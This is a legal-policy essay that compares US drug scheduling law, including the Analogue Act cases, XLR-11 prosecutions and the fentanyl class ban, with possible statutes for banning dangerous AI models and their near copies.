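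Linker and Borden represent Thomas Keller, a pain doctor whom a jury convicted of illegally distributing controlled drugs. Doctors may prescribe such drugs, but only a regulation from the Attorney General defines where prescribing ends and drug dealing begins. They argued that Congress had given almost no guidance for that regulation. As a fallback, they asked the Court to hold Keller's petition until it had ruled on Pheasant's. The Court denied Pheasant's petition on 7 December, which removed that reason to wait.

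Keller's petition is most useful for an AI law where it presents temporary scheduling as an example of proper guidance. His lawyers list the findings and factors in section 811(h) to show what the prescribing rule lacks. If even critics of broad delegation accept that model, an AI statute with comparable detail would have a good chance of surviving a stricter test.

Two other doctrines now restrict agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended Chevron deference and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, but judges decide the limits of that discretion.

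The Supreme Court is considering whether trial judges should defer to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's reading of its own guidelines. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Gorsuch fears a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, but his colleagues seem less worried.

### An AI statute with one sentence of guidance

Suppose Congress passes a statute that lets an agency prohibit any AI system that poses "an imminent hazard to public safety" and makes it a crime to run a prohibited system, with no other provisions. A developer charged under the statute could base a challenge on five premises.

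1. The agency is writing criminal law. A model that was legal on Monday is illegal on Tuesday because an official signed an order. The government would reply, as the Third Circuit did in the Toubys' case, that Congress created the crime and the agency only identifies the systems it covers. Sauer and colleagues make the same argument about DEA, and compare scheduling to designating the ports where foreigners may enter the country. This reply is convincing if Congress has written the offence and fixed the punishment. It would be much weaker if the agency could set the sentence.

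2. Criminal rules need stricter guidance. The government would answer that the Supreme Court has never adopted such a rule, and that since *Touby* it has applied the ordinary test in *Gundy* and in a 1996 case on the death penalty in military courts. That is the better reading of current law, but a later Court could adopt the rule without overturning *Touby*.

3. The phrase provides too little guidance. The government would point out that the Toubys accepted almost the same words, and that "public interest" is vaguer. But in *Touby* the words came with factors and findings, in a statute about drug abuse. By itself, "hazard to public safety" could refer to a model that hacks power stations, one that gives bad medical advice, or one that spreads rumours during a riot. The Consumer Product Safety Act is more careful. It defines an imminently hazardous product as one with an imminent and unreasonable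 risk of death, serious illness or severe injury, and it sends the agency to a federal court for an order. The bare AI statute would probably survive the ordinary test and fail a stricter one.

4. Banning leading AI models is a major question. The government has a good reply here, since the doctrine mostly catches agencies that find large new powers in old or unrelated statutes, and this statute would mention AI systems explicitly. But the reply covers only what Congress clearly authorised. An agency that used emergency orders to build a permanent licensing system for every frontier model would be in trouble.

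5. The agency could stretch the phrase to cover whatever it likes. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what "imminent" means, though it would normally still respect the agency's factual findings if the evidence supported them. This limits the agency, but it also helps the government defend the statute. Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the end of Chevron deference had eased many of the concerns about broad delegation.

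The developer would probably lose today, and its best hope is the third premise. The statute may still be bad policy. In *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, Farber (2026) rejects Gorsuch's remedy but agrees that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse. An administration could use a one-sentence statute against a company it disliked, and the company would have little text to rely on in court.

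### Wording that would make the statute safer

Congress could reduce the legal risk by writing into the AI statute the kinds of limits that persuaded the Court in *Touby*. In plain words, the emergency power might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

1. It is a crime to run, sell or publish an AI system while knowing that an order under this law prohibits it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.
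2. The agency may prohibit a system only if it finds a substantial risk that the system will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from an attack on infrastructure, help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or the system's escape from its operator's control.
3. A hazard is imminent if the harm, or a step that nobody can reverse, is likely before the agency could finish an ordinary designation. Publishing the weights counts as such a step.
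4. The agency must consider test results for the version it names, any known incidents, what people can already do with public systems, and the benefits that an order would interrupt.
5. The agency must explain why a narrower order would not be enough.
6. The agency may not act because of the opinions a system expresses, or to help a competitor.
7. The developer may ask a court to cancel the order, and a defendant may challenge it at trial.
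8. The director of a named office makes the decision and may not delegate it.

The first clause leaves the definition of the offence and its punishment with Congress, and protects someone who runs a system without knowing about the order. The second and fourth clauses are the main answer to the third premise, because a judge could compare the agency's findings with them. The third clause matters more for AI than for drugs. Euphoria was already in circulation when DEA acted, but an AI agency would often have to act before anyone had been hurt, and a judge might not call a harm imminent if it was still months away. The last clause avoids the MDMA problem, but it could delay an order if the director is unavailable in an emergency, so Congress might also name a deputy.

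These limits would also make the law less flexible. A list of three dangers would miss, for example, a model that caused a financial crash by manipulating markets, and Congress delegates in large part to catch dangers it did not foresee. Congress could add a general clause for other harms of similar size, with only civil consequences. The agency would ask a court to enforce an order issued under that clause, and only someone who defied the court would risk prison. A civil clause would largely avoid the question *Touby* left open, which was about criminal penalties.

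Civil enforcement should work reasonably well against frontier developers, who are few, easy to find and rich enough to pay large fines. It would be much less effective against an anonymous person who copied stolen weights, and criminal penalties would still be useful in that case.

### Publishing weights and research

Even a carefully limited delegation could violate the First Amendment if the agency used it to stop people from publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The order was aimed at what the program did, and such a restriction can stand if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to the ideas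 expressed and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

Model weights are probably closer to the DVD program. Hardly anyone reads them to learn what their author thinks, and the danger comes from running them. The objection still has some force, because researchers study weights to learn how models work, and developers publish them partly for that reason. An order would be easier to defend if it covered one dangerous model and let accredited researchers keep their access.

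Research papers are ordinary speech, and courts are especially hostile to orders that block publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An AI agency that tried to suppress a paper on a dangerous training method would face the same legal burden, and similar information would probably appear elsewhere too. Congress would do better to limit the emergency power to weights and other files that let someone run a prohibited system, and to exempt papers explicitly.

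## Catching near copies: the Analogue Act

An emergency order applies only to the substances it names, so a chemist can escape it by making something slightly different. In 1986 Congress tried to close this gap with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act. It lets prosecutors treat a close copy of a listed drug as if it were already in Schedule I, without any prior findings by DEA or HHS. But nobody can be sure the Act covers a particular drug until a jury decides.

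### What counts as an analogue

The definition, in section 802(32) of title 21, has three clauses:

1. The substance has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
2. As a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen, it acts on the central nervous system in a substantially similar way to a drug in Schedule I or II, or more strongly.
3. A particular person represents or intends it to have such an effect.

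The third clause depends on the seller as well as the substance. The same powder could meet it when a dealer sells it as "legal cocaine" but not when a chemical supplier sells it as a reagent.

The definition excludes drugs that are already scheduled, approved by the FDA, or being tested under an FDA exemption. Section 813 adds that an analogue counts as a Schedule I drug only "to the extent intended for human consumption", which protects industrial chemicals. Sellers responded by printing "not for human consumption" on the packet. In 2018 Congress listed evidence of intent that courts may consider, such as marketing and price, and provided that the label alone does not prove that a substance was not intended for human consumption.

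The definition has an "or" between its second and third clauses and nothing between the first and second, so prosecutors argued that meeting any one clause made a substance an analogue. Judge Babcock (1992) rejected that reading in *United States v. Forbes*. He wrote that if similar effect were enough, concentrated alcohol or caffeine would be an analogue, and if a seller's claims were enough, so would powdered sugar when someone passed it off as cocaine. The House of Representatives had passed a version with "and" after the first clause, but the word disappeared from the final text without explanation.

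Most courts now require a similar structure plus a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended. The Supreme Court has assumed, without deciding, that this reading is correct, and the government has repeatedly conceded it.

Each jury decides from the evidence in its own trial whether a drug is an analogue. Its verdict doesn't add the drug to a schedule or make it legal for the next seller. The government does not publish a list of the substances it intends to prosecute as analogues, according to Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), who represented two convicted sellers in a petition to the Supreme Court.

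### AET and 1,4-butanediol

The Fifth Amendment forbids vague criminal laws. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it leaves police and juries to make up their own standards. Defendants have often argued that "substantially similar" fails this test, and the defendants in *Forbes* won on that argument.

The drug was alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), which Upjohn began selling as an antidepressant in 1960. Upjohn withdrew it after some patients suffered toxic side effects, but the public could still buy it from two chemical manufacturers. Prosecutors said it was an analogue of DMT and DET, two Schedule I hallucinogens.

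DEA's own chemists disagreed about whether AET was substantially similar to DMT and DET. Frank Sapienza testified that it was, because all three belong to the tryptamine family and have some of the same effects. Roger Ely looked at another part of the molecule and concluded that it was not, because AET is a primary amine, whose nitrogen atom is attached to one carbon, while DMT and DET are tertiary amines, whose nitrogen is attached to three. Sapienza acknowledged that reputable scientists disagreed even about the method for judging similarity.

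A federal prosecutor had already declined to charge Forbes over AET in 1990 because of this disagreement, and Forbes had obtained the DEA report that recorded this. Babcock dismissed the case, reasoning that a defendant could not find out in advance whether AET was an analogue if the government's own chemists did not know. The following year, DEA put AET in Schedule I by temporary order, which settled the question for later sellers.

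The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Roberts* (2004). The defendants had allegedly sold 1,4-butanediol, an industrial solvent that puts people into a deep sleep, through a New York health food store. Prosecutors called it an analogue of GHB, a sedative that Congress had placed in Schedule I in 2000.

The experts agreed on the chemistry. The two molecules differ by two atoms, because GHB has an oxygen atom where 1,4-butanediol has two hydrogens. That makes GHB an acid and 1,4-butanediol an alcohol, with different boiling points and reactivity. GHB's carbon chain folds back on itself, while 1,4-butanediol's is straight. When someone swallows 1,4-butanediol, the body converts it into GHB in two steps.

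The experts still disagreed about whether the structures were substantially similar. Two chemistry professors for the defence said they were not, because chemists put acids and alcohols in fundamentally different categories. DEA's chemist said they were, because the molecules look alike in a flat diagram. The trial judge found the law too vague. He also noted that ten natural substances resembled GHB and that the government had prosecuted nobody for selling them.

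The appeals court reversed him. It doubted that a matching diagram would always be enough, because changing one or two atoms can sometimes transform a drug. It also declined to hold that conversion in the body was enough, because two very different molecules might then count as similar. But the court found that the two facts together made this an easy case. In a footnote, it said Congress could have given the public clear notice by listing known analogues and letting an official extend the list, and called it "perhaps unfortunate" that Congress had not done so.

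It is easier to accept *Roberts* than to generalise from *Forbes*. A person who swallows 1,4-butanediol ends up with a banned drug in his blood, so the experts' dispute about categories hardly matters. There was no comparable fact about AET, the drug in *Forbes*, to settle the argument.

### Putting a number on similarity

Chemists do have ways to measure similarity. A common one is the Tanimoto coefficient, which compares lists of structural features. If one molecule has *a* features, another has *b*, and they share *c*, then

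T = c / (a + b − c)

The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). The molecules from *Roberts* make a small example:

| Feature | GHB | 1,4-butanediol |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of four carbon atoms | Yes | Yes |
| Oxygen–hydrogen bond | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon–oxygen single bond | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon–oxygen double bond | Yes | No |
| Acid group | Yes | No |
| Alcohol group at both ends | No | Yes |

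With only the first four features, GHB has four, 1,4-butanediol has three and they share three, so T = 3 / (4 + 3 − 3) = 0.75. With all six, GHB has five, 1,4-butanediol has four and they still share three, so T = 3 / (5 + 4 − 3) = 0.5. The score differs only because the chosen features differ. Real software compares hundreds or thousands of features, but somebody still has to choose them, and different choices can rank the same pairs differently.

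The coefficient in this form also gives every feature equal weight, although one atom may affect the body far more than ten others. The Act sets no cutoff, so a chemist can report that T is 0.75, but whether 0.75 is "substantial" is a legal judgment. Congress could settle that question by enacting one method and one cutoff, say 0.7, but underground chemists could then use the same software to design drugs that score just below it.

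### What the seller has to know

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. The owner paid $15 a gram and charged her customers $30 to $70. Some packets listed controlled drugs and said the powder contained none of them or their analogues. McFadden said he had not known that the law treated his products as controlled substances. The trial judge told the jury that it need only find that he knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it.

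In *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The government must prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance, and it can do so in two ways:

- He knew that the CSA or the Analogue Act controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was. Hiding the business or dodging the police can be evidence of this.
- He knew which substance it was and knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

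The second route follows the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the Court took that rule too far when it said that, for listed drugs, knowing the drug's identity is enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants is controlled, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone. The answer is hydrocodone, but his point was that many people could know exactly which drug they had and still get this wrong.

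The Court also said that a knowledge requirement reduces the danger of vagueness, because it protects people who break the law by accident. Babcock had believed that the Act contained no such requirement, so *McFadden* removed one of his reasons for dismissing the case against Forbes. The protection is limited, though, because substantial similarity is a matter of opinion. A seller can know that two molecules share a ring and differ by a fluorine atom, but it is hard to say what it would mean to know, before the jury has voted, that they are substantially similar.

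### The XLR-11 trials

Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie ran Zencense, a company that made "spice", plant material sprayed with synthetic cannabinoids. The spice industry first relied on the cannabinoid JWH-018, but switched to AM-2201 after learning that DEA would control JWH-018 from 1 March 2011. When Congress prepared to ban AM-2201 in July 2012, many sellers moved to XLR-11, which DEA did not list until May 2013. A Zencense employee testified that the company knew it was "just staying one step ahead of legality".

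Zencense called its product potpourri and told staff to say "aromas" instead of "flavors". But the product cost about 90 times as much as ordinary potpourri, and the company kept stock in secret storage units in case of a raid. When a DEA agent asked Ritchie whether people smoked it, he replied, "I don't know and I don't want to know", according to the government's brief by Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024).

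Prosecutors charged both men with selling XLR-11, which they alleged was an analogue of JWH-018. The molecules share a core structure called an acylindole. XLR-11 has an added fluorine atom at one end and a ring of three carbon atoms in place of a double ring at the other.

The government's chemist, Greg Endres, said the structures were substantially similar. He admitted that the phrase has no scientific definition, that he had used his own criteria, and that reasonable chemists could disagree. Gregory Dudley, a professor who testified for the defence, said there was a consensus against Endres's view. Arthur Berrier, a former DEA chemist, had told the agency while he worked there that XLR-11 was not substantially similar. The judge instructed the jury to give the phrase its everyday meaning, and the prosecutor told jurors that the decision was theirs, not the chemists'.

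The jury convicted both men on every drug count involving XLR-11, and each received 20 years in prison. But it acquitted them on two counts involving AM-2201, which is closer to JWH-018. AM-2201 differs only by the added fluorine atom, while XLR-11 also has the new ring. Jurors do not give reasons, and they may have had doubts about something other than structure. In Texas, another jury acquitted a retailer of all analogue charges over Zencense products that contained XLR-11. Listing XLR-11 as a controlled substance would at least have settled its legal status for both juries.

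In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions for dealing in XLR-11. The court said prosecutors can prove similar structure by showing that the two drugs share a significant core of atoms and bonds, and that the remaining differences don't materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. It didn't rule out other ways to prove it. Jordan Trecki, a government pharmacologist, had explained that a small structural change sometimes makes a drug stop working, which scientists call an activity cliff. He said the changes in XLR-11 had kept and even intensified the effect.

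Felman and colleagues objected that this test folds the structure requirement into the effect requirement. They said the two molecules share an indole, a building block found throughout nature and medicinal chemistry. If sharing it is enough, any indole drug with a cannabis-like effect becomes an analogue of JWH-018. They also reported that a group of independent scientists had tried to write a method for evaluating analogues but disbanded because they couldn't agree on criteria.

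Prelogar and colleagues answered that jurors routinely choose between experts and that the American Chemical Society had assured Congress in 1985 that scientists could apply the phrase. They also pointed out that appeals courts had rejected every vagueness challenge to the Act.

Each side has a point. Ritchie and Galecki are poor examples of people caught by surprise, since they hid their stock and dropped each chemical as it was banned. But their behaviour is evidence only of what they knew, not of whether the molecules are alike. If an honest company had asked six chemistry professors about XLR-11, all six could have said it was legal.

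### An analogue clause for AI

An AI version of the Act would cover models that no agency has designated but that closely resemble a designated one. The structure of a model could mean three things:

- **Shared weights:** some or all of the model's numbers come from the designated model, perhaps with small changes.
- **Architecture:** the two models have the same design, such as the type, number and arrangement of their layers.
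- **Training lineage:** the developer started from the designated model or trained on text that it produced.

A model would be similar in effect if it matched or exceeded a restricted model's dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, on tests that the law or an agency specifies. As in drug law, the clause could also cover a supplier who claims that a model has those capabilities or intends it to have them. The counterpart of "human consumption" might be making the model available to others or letting it act outside a sealed test environment. The clause would then not cover researchers who study a copy in isolation.

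Shared weights are the easiest of these to prove. Training normally starts from random numbers, so models that two companies trained separately should have unrelated weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a statistical test on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They measure how closely two models' weights or internal signals match, then rearrange one model's internal units in ways that do not affect its behaviour and measure again. If the original pair matches far better than the rearranged ones, the models almost certainly have a common ancestor. The test identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, including pairs where one or both models had further training.

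Someone hiding a copy could rearrange its units, so the researchers built a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This test still works after someone rearranges the units or even retrains individual layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact error rate. Both tests require the weights of both models, which an agency would have to obtain from the developers.

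Investigators can also compare what two models write. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same prompts and tested whether a model's answers matched those of its suspected parent more often than unrelated models' answers did. In trials on more than 600 small models, the method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived from the suspected parent.

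These results are good enough to give an investigator leads, but they are weak evidence for a criminal court. A flag would also be less reliable on a website where few models are illegal copies. Suppose a test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 20 of 1,000 models on the site derive from a designated one, the test would flag 17 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only 17 of the 66 flagged models, about a quarter, would be real derivatives. An agency should use such a test to decide whose weights to demand, and then compare the weights directly.

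### Four kinds of near copy

The table applies the clause to four models. It assumes that a common architecture alone does not count as similar structure.

| Model | Similar structure? | Similar effect? | If the law requires both | If effect alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of a designated model | Yes | Usually | Usually covered | Usually covered |
| Model distilled from a designated one | Only if lineage includes training data | Sometimes | Depends on the wording | Covered if it tests high enough |
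| Independently trained equal | No | Yes | Escapes | Covered |
| Unrelated, undesignated model with better tools | No | Possibly | Escapes | Covered if the tools raise it high enough |

A fine-tuned copy is an existing model that someone has trained a little further. It is the closest match to the drugs Congress had in mind in 1986, because it is a slightly altered version of something already restricted. Requiring similar effect would also exempt a developer who had removed the dangerous capability, much as it would exempt the maker of a drug analogue that a small chemical change had made inactive. The agency would need to check that the capability was gone and not just hidden, since a little more training might bring it back.

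A distilled model is trained on another model's answers. It can have a different architecture and weights trained from scratch, so the weight tests would probably find no common ancestor. The original developer's records of who sent its model millions of questions may be better evidence than anything in the new model. Distillation would be the obvious way to avoid the statute if its definition of lineage left out training data. But a definition that counted any amount of training data could cover a model whose developer had collected a few thousand of the designated model's answers from public web pages.

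The most serious gap is that a rival company could independently train a model with the same capabilities, which would be just as dangerous. Prosecutors might point to the architecture, because most leading language models are variations on one design, the transformer. But this repeats the dispute over the indole core. If the transformer counts as a shared core, nearly every language model meets the structure requirement, so the requirement excludes almost nothing. Otherwise, the rule does not cover the rival's model.

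Better tools can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Suppose an agency tests and clears a model, and a customer then connects it to software that makes it as good at hacking as a designated model from another company. If having a similar effect is enough to make a model illegal, the same file could be legal on one computer and illegal on another, and its developer might not know. The fairest rule would restrict the combination of model and software and hold the person who assembled it responsible.

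Dropping the structure requirement would therefore close two gaps, but the law would then cover far too much. The drug definition includes any effect "similar to or greater than" that of a listed drug. If an AI statute used the same words, every later model that outperformed the designated one on the specified tests would be illegal as soon as it existed, without any official having weighed its benefits. A security company's tool for finding software flaws might qualify too. If a supplier's claims were also enough on their own, the clause would cover a weak chatbot falsely sold as a powerful hacking tool. The seller would be guilty of fraud, but the chatbot would be harmless, like the powdered sugar in Babcock's example.

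The structure requirement is more useful for drugs than for AI, because it keeps coffee and alcohol out of a law aimed at copies of heroin. For AI, it would exclude the kind of near copy a serious competitor is most likely to make, an independently developed model with equivalent capabilities. It would be reasonable to limit the analogue clause to models that share weights with a restricted model or are substantially distilled from one, where the developer knowingly started from that model. The agency could handle independently developed equivalents through ordinary or emergency designation, after testing each one.

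Copying the knowledge requirement from *McFadden* would give developers who fear prosecution a reason not to test their models. Someone who fine-tunes a designated model knows where it came from, but may not know how dangerous the result is unless he tests it. Drug law partly addresses this problem. In the XLR-11 case, the Ninth Circuit accepted that jurors may treat a defendant as knowing something if he was aware that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning the truth. An AI statute could address the problem more directly by requiring anyone who modifies a designated model to test the modified version before release.

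### Fixed lines or open standards

Some writers on AI would reject the "substantially similar" standard altogether. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, argues for bright lines, meaning limits precise enough for anyone to check. It criticizes proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as whatever could cause human extinction, on the grounds that such a definition cannot be applied until it is too late.

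The post's model is nuclear agreements, which use measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An AI ban would need similar thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous replication. It would also need strict liability, so that a company that crossed a threshold would be liable whatever it knew or intended. Ordinary criminal law can be somewhat vague because its mistakes do not end civilisation and the threat of prison discourages people from testing its limits. The lawyer expects an AI ban to rely on fines instead, which companies could treat as a cost of doing business. Multinationals already arrange their taxes up to the legal limit, and in the lawyer's estimate they get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

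A commenter named Harold, who works in Tokyo, drew the opposite lesson from tax. In his experience, Japan's tax authority deters avoidance by keeping the limits ambiguous and deciding for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers, but does not let anyone exploit loopholes in those answers in bad faith. He thinks an AI authority could work the same way. The lawyer was interested but doubted that this approach would work in Europe without strict liability, and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects abroad.

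The history of spice gives both of them some support. Each new listing drew a clear line, and manufacturers had a legal replacement ready before it took effect. But the Analogue Act's vagueness did not stop Zencense from selling XLR-11, even though the Act had been in force for more than 25 years when the company started. The Act did let prosecutors punish people whose drugs were not on the schedules. No one knows how many others it deterred, because court records don't include people who decided not to sell a drug.

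A bright line can also be in the wrong place. Another commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of the US ban on "assault weapons", which defined many of the guns by military-looking features but left some more powerful hunting rifles legal. A training compute threshold could fail in the same way if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute. The post's own examples are not very clear lines either. Unlike plutonium, which can be weighed, "systematic deception" has to be tested for, and a model's score can depend on who runs the test.

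The choice of standard also affects how the law can treat mistakes. Strict liability is tolerable when a company can check whether it complies by looking at a published number. If the standard is "substantially similar", it is much harder to justify punishing someone who honestly misjudged it, so the law needs a knowledge requirement, which leads to longer trials and more acquittals.

Congress can combine the two, as it did for drugs, with the schedules as bright lines and the Analogue Act as the backstop. The Analogue Act lacks the published advice that makes Japan's approach bearable, but an AI agency could provide it. When a developer asked whether a planned model would count as an analogue, the agency would answer within perhaps 30 days and publish the answer with trade secrets removed. A developer who had disclosed all the relevant facts could rely on the answer until the agency withdrew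 it. The published answers would come close to the list that the court in *Roberts* wished Congress had created. Each answer would also give evaders a slightly better idea of where the line is, so the agency would have to be free to change its mind about future models.

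## Banning a whole class by definition

A class-wide ban makes every substance that fits a structural description illegal, including substances nobody has made yet. An ordinary schedule entry does not cover a drug's close chemical relatives, and under the Analogue Act a jury decides their status. With a class definition, a chemist can usually determine whether a molecule is banned by checking it against the text before making it.

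The main American example is the ban on fentanyl-related substances. Fentanyl itself, an opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, is in Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain.

### From 17 separate orders to one definition

Altered versions of fentanyl began to cause deaths in California in 1979, as Weedn, Zaney and colleagues (2021) recount in *Fentanyl-related substance scheduling as an effective drug control strategy*. A new wave started in 2013 with acetyl fentanyl. New variants kept appearing after DEA banned that one, according to the agency's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Between 2015 and 1 February 2018, DEA temporarily scheduled 17 variants individually. While reviewing them, it learned of at least 492 deaths, although only a limited number of jurisdictions had supplied information.

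On 6 February 2018, DEA used its temporary power to put the whole class in Schedule I. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that DEA based its definition on one that Britain had used since 1986.

DEA then had trouble making the ban permanent, because ordinary scheduling requires an evaluation from HHS. DEA asked for an evaluation of the entire class in February 2020, but HHS doubted that it could evaluate so many substances, some of which did not exist. Congress instead extended the order by statute, 10 times according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. On the morning of a hearing by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021), members introduced a spending bill that extended the order by only three weeks, to 18 February 2022.

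The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, or HALT Fentanyl Act, made the ban permanent in July 2025. Congress did not need the evaluation that had delayed the DEA. The Act lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances in the class, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not on the list.

### Applying the definition to one molecule

A fentanyl molecule has four main parts. Piperidine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen, is in the middle. A phenethyl group, which is a benzene ring on a two-carbon chain, is attached to that nitrogen. A second nitrogen is attached to the opposite side of the piperidine and holds another benzene ring (the aniline ring) and a short chain called a propionyl group.

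The HALT Fentanyl Act lists five changes to fentanyl's chemical structure. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of them.

| Clause | Part of fentanyl | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Benzene ring of the phenethyl group | Replace it with any other single ring |
| B | Phenethyl group | Attach one of eight kinds of small group, such as a fluorine atom |
| C | Piperidine ring | Attach one of ten kinds of small group |
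| D | Aniline ring | Replace it with any aromatic single ring |
| E | Propionyl group | Replace it with any other acyl group, meaning one that joins on through a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen |

DEA identified benzoyl fentanyl as a member of the class in 2021. Its chemical name is N-(1-phenethylpiperidin-4-yl)-N-phenylbenzamide. The first part of the name shows that it has the same phenethyl group and piperidine ring as fentanyl, and "N-phenyl" shows that it has the same aniline ring. "Benzamide" means that it has a benzoyl group where fentanyl has a propionyl group. Benzoyl is an acyl group, so clause E applies and the substance is in the class without anyone having to show what it does to a person. DEA later gave benzoyl fentanyl its own entry in Schedule I, but the 2018 order had already made it illegal.

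Benzylfentanyl falls outside the class despite its name. Its benzene ring is attached to the piperidine by one carbon atom instead of two, and none of the five clauses covers a shorter chain. DEA left the shorter chain out on purpose. In 1985 it temporarily scheduled benzylfentanyl and a related compound, thenylfentanyl, partly because they resembled fentanyl. It removed both a year later after finding no evidence of abuse potential.

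### How many members anyone has tested

Small changes at several places on a molecule can be combined to make many new molecules. If a chemist has seven alternatives for each of fentanyl's four parts and can also leave any part alone, the number of new molecules is 8⁴ − 1 = 4,095. Official estimates are similar. Weedn and colleagues cite a government figure of 3,024 possible derivatives. *The Overdose Crisis* (Chester, 2021), testimony from the White House drug policy office, raised the estimate to as many as 4,800. According to *Antinociceptive Effect and Hyperalgesia of Fentanyl and Its Analogues*, scientists have described more than 1,400 fentanyl analogues, and countries have reported over 80 to UNODC.

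HHS had analysed 15 members of the class by March 2021 and found that all 15 activated the opioid receptor and had a high potential for abuse. But DEA had found these substances through police laboratories, and traffickers presumably sell the variants that work. The results are therefore little evidence that the definition is right about the thousands of other variants that nobody has tried to sell.

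By December 2021, researchers had studied more than 25 of the substances, less than 1% of either official estimate. FDA's Douglas Throckmorton told the House hearing that one of them had "no activity to turn on the opioid receptor", according to RAPS's *Legislators have mixed views*. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the class ban, says in *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* that several were inert and at least one might work as an antidote.

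This class could quite plausibly contain an antidote. Naloxone, the standard treatment for an opioid overdose, is structurally very similar to morphine but blocks the opioid receptor instead of activating it. Newswise's *The solution to death from a fentanyl overdose* describes a University of Michigan team that tested 70 fentanyl variants, hoping to find one that blocks fentanyl's effects in the same way.

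The class could also contain painkillers. GAO counted 31 substances that fit the definition but already had their own schedule entries. Five of them, including remifentanil, which anaesthetists use during surgery, were in Schedule II because they had a medical use. If the class ban had come first, all five would have started in Schedule I.

A federal working group recommended in 2019 that Congress combine the class ban with a quick process for removing individual substances from it. HHS would consider only four of the eight factors, and DEA would have to act within 90 days on a substance with no abuse potential and within 180 days on one with low potential. The Biden administration later proposed letting courts reduce the sentence of anyone convicted over a substance that officials then removed. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related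 Substances* (2025) notes that the Act has no quick removal process and applies mandatory minimum sentences to some offences involving the class.

The Act's worst feature is probably that it provides no way to remove substances banned by mistake. A ban on untested substances is easier to defend if officials can correct its mistakes quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) objected that the class ban would worsen mass incarceration and racial disparities in prison. A defendant could argue under the Analogue Act that his powder did not act like fentanyl, but that argument is irrelevant under the class ban.

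### What happened to the new variants

Supporters most often cite figures from GAO. Police laboratories reported 7,058 encounters in 2016 and 2017 with fentanyl variants that DEA had not scheduled by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 787, a fall of 89%. Chester gave Congress this comparison as evidence for a permanent ban.

Most of the fall may come from how GAO counted. Shortly before the class order, DEA had scheduled 11 variants by name, so GAO left them out of the second total. Laboratories reported those 11 variants 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. The first total appears to include them, since DEA had not yet scheduled them by name. Adding them back gives 5,852 encounters in the second period, only 17% below the first.

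The count of new variants is better evidence. Weedn and colleagues write that for a time new drugs appeared about every two weeks, and that the appearance of new fentanyl variants "died away" in 2018. Westlake (2023), a doctor who calls himself the main architect of the policy, testified that 12 of the 36 new members of the class found so far had appeared since 2018. Both sources favour the ban, but a drop from roughly two a month to two or three a year would be hard to explain by how the variants were counted.

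The ban did not stop the rise in overdose deaths, and was unlikely to, because fentanyl itself was already illegal outside medicine and traffickers sold far more of it than of any variant. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its variants fell. This suggests that traffickers went back to fentanyl once the variants lost their legal advantage.

Federal prosecutors also made little use of the ban in court, bringing eight cases under it by December 2020. They liked it because opposing chemists no longer had to argue about similarity in front of a jury. The small number of cases could mean that the ban deterred people, but federal public defenders told GAO that existing law already covered the harmful variants.

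### Separating the American order from China's ban

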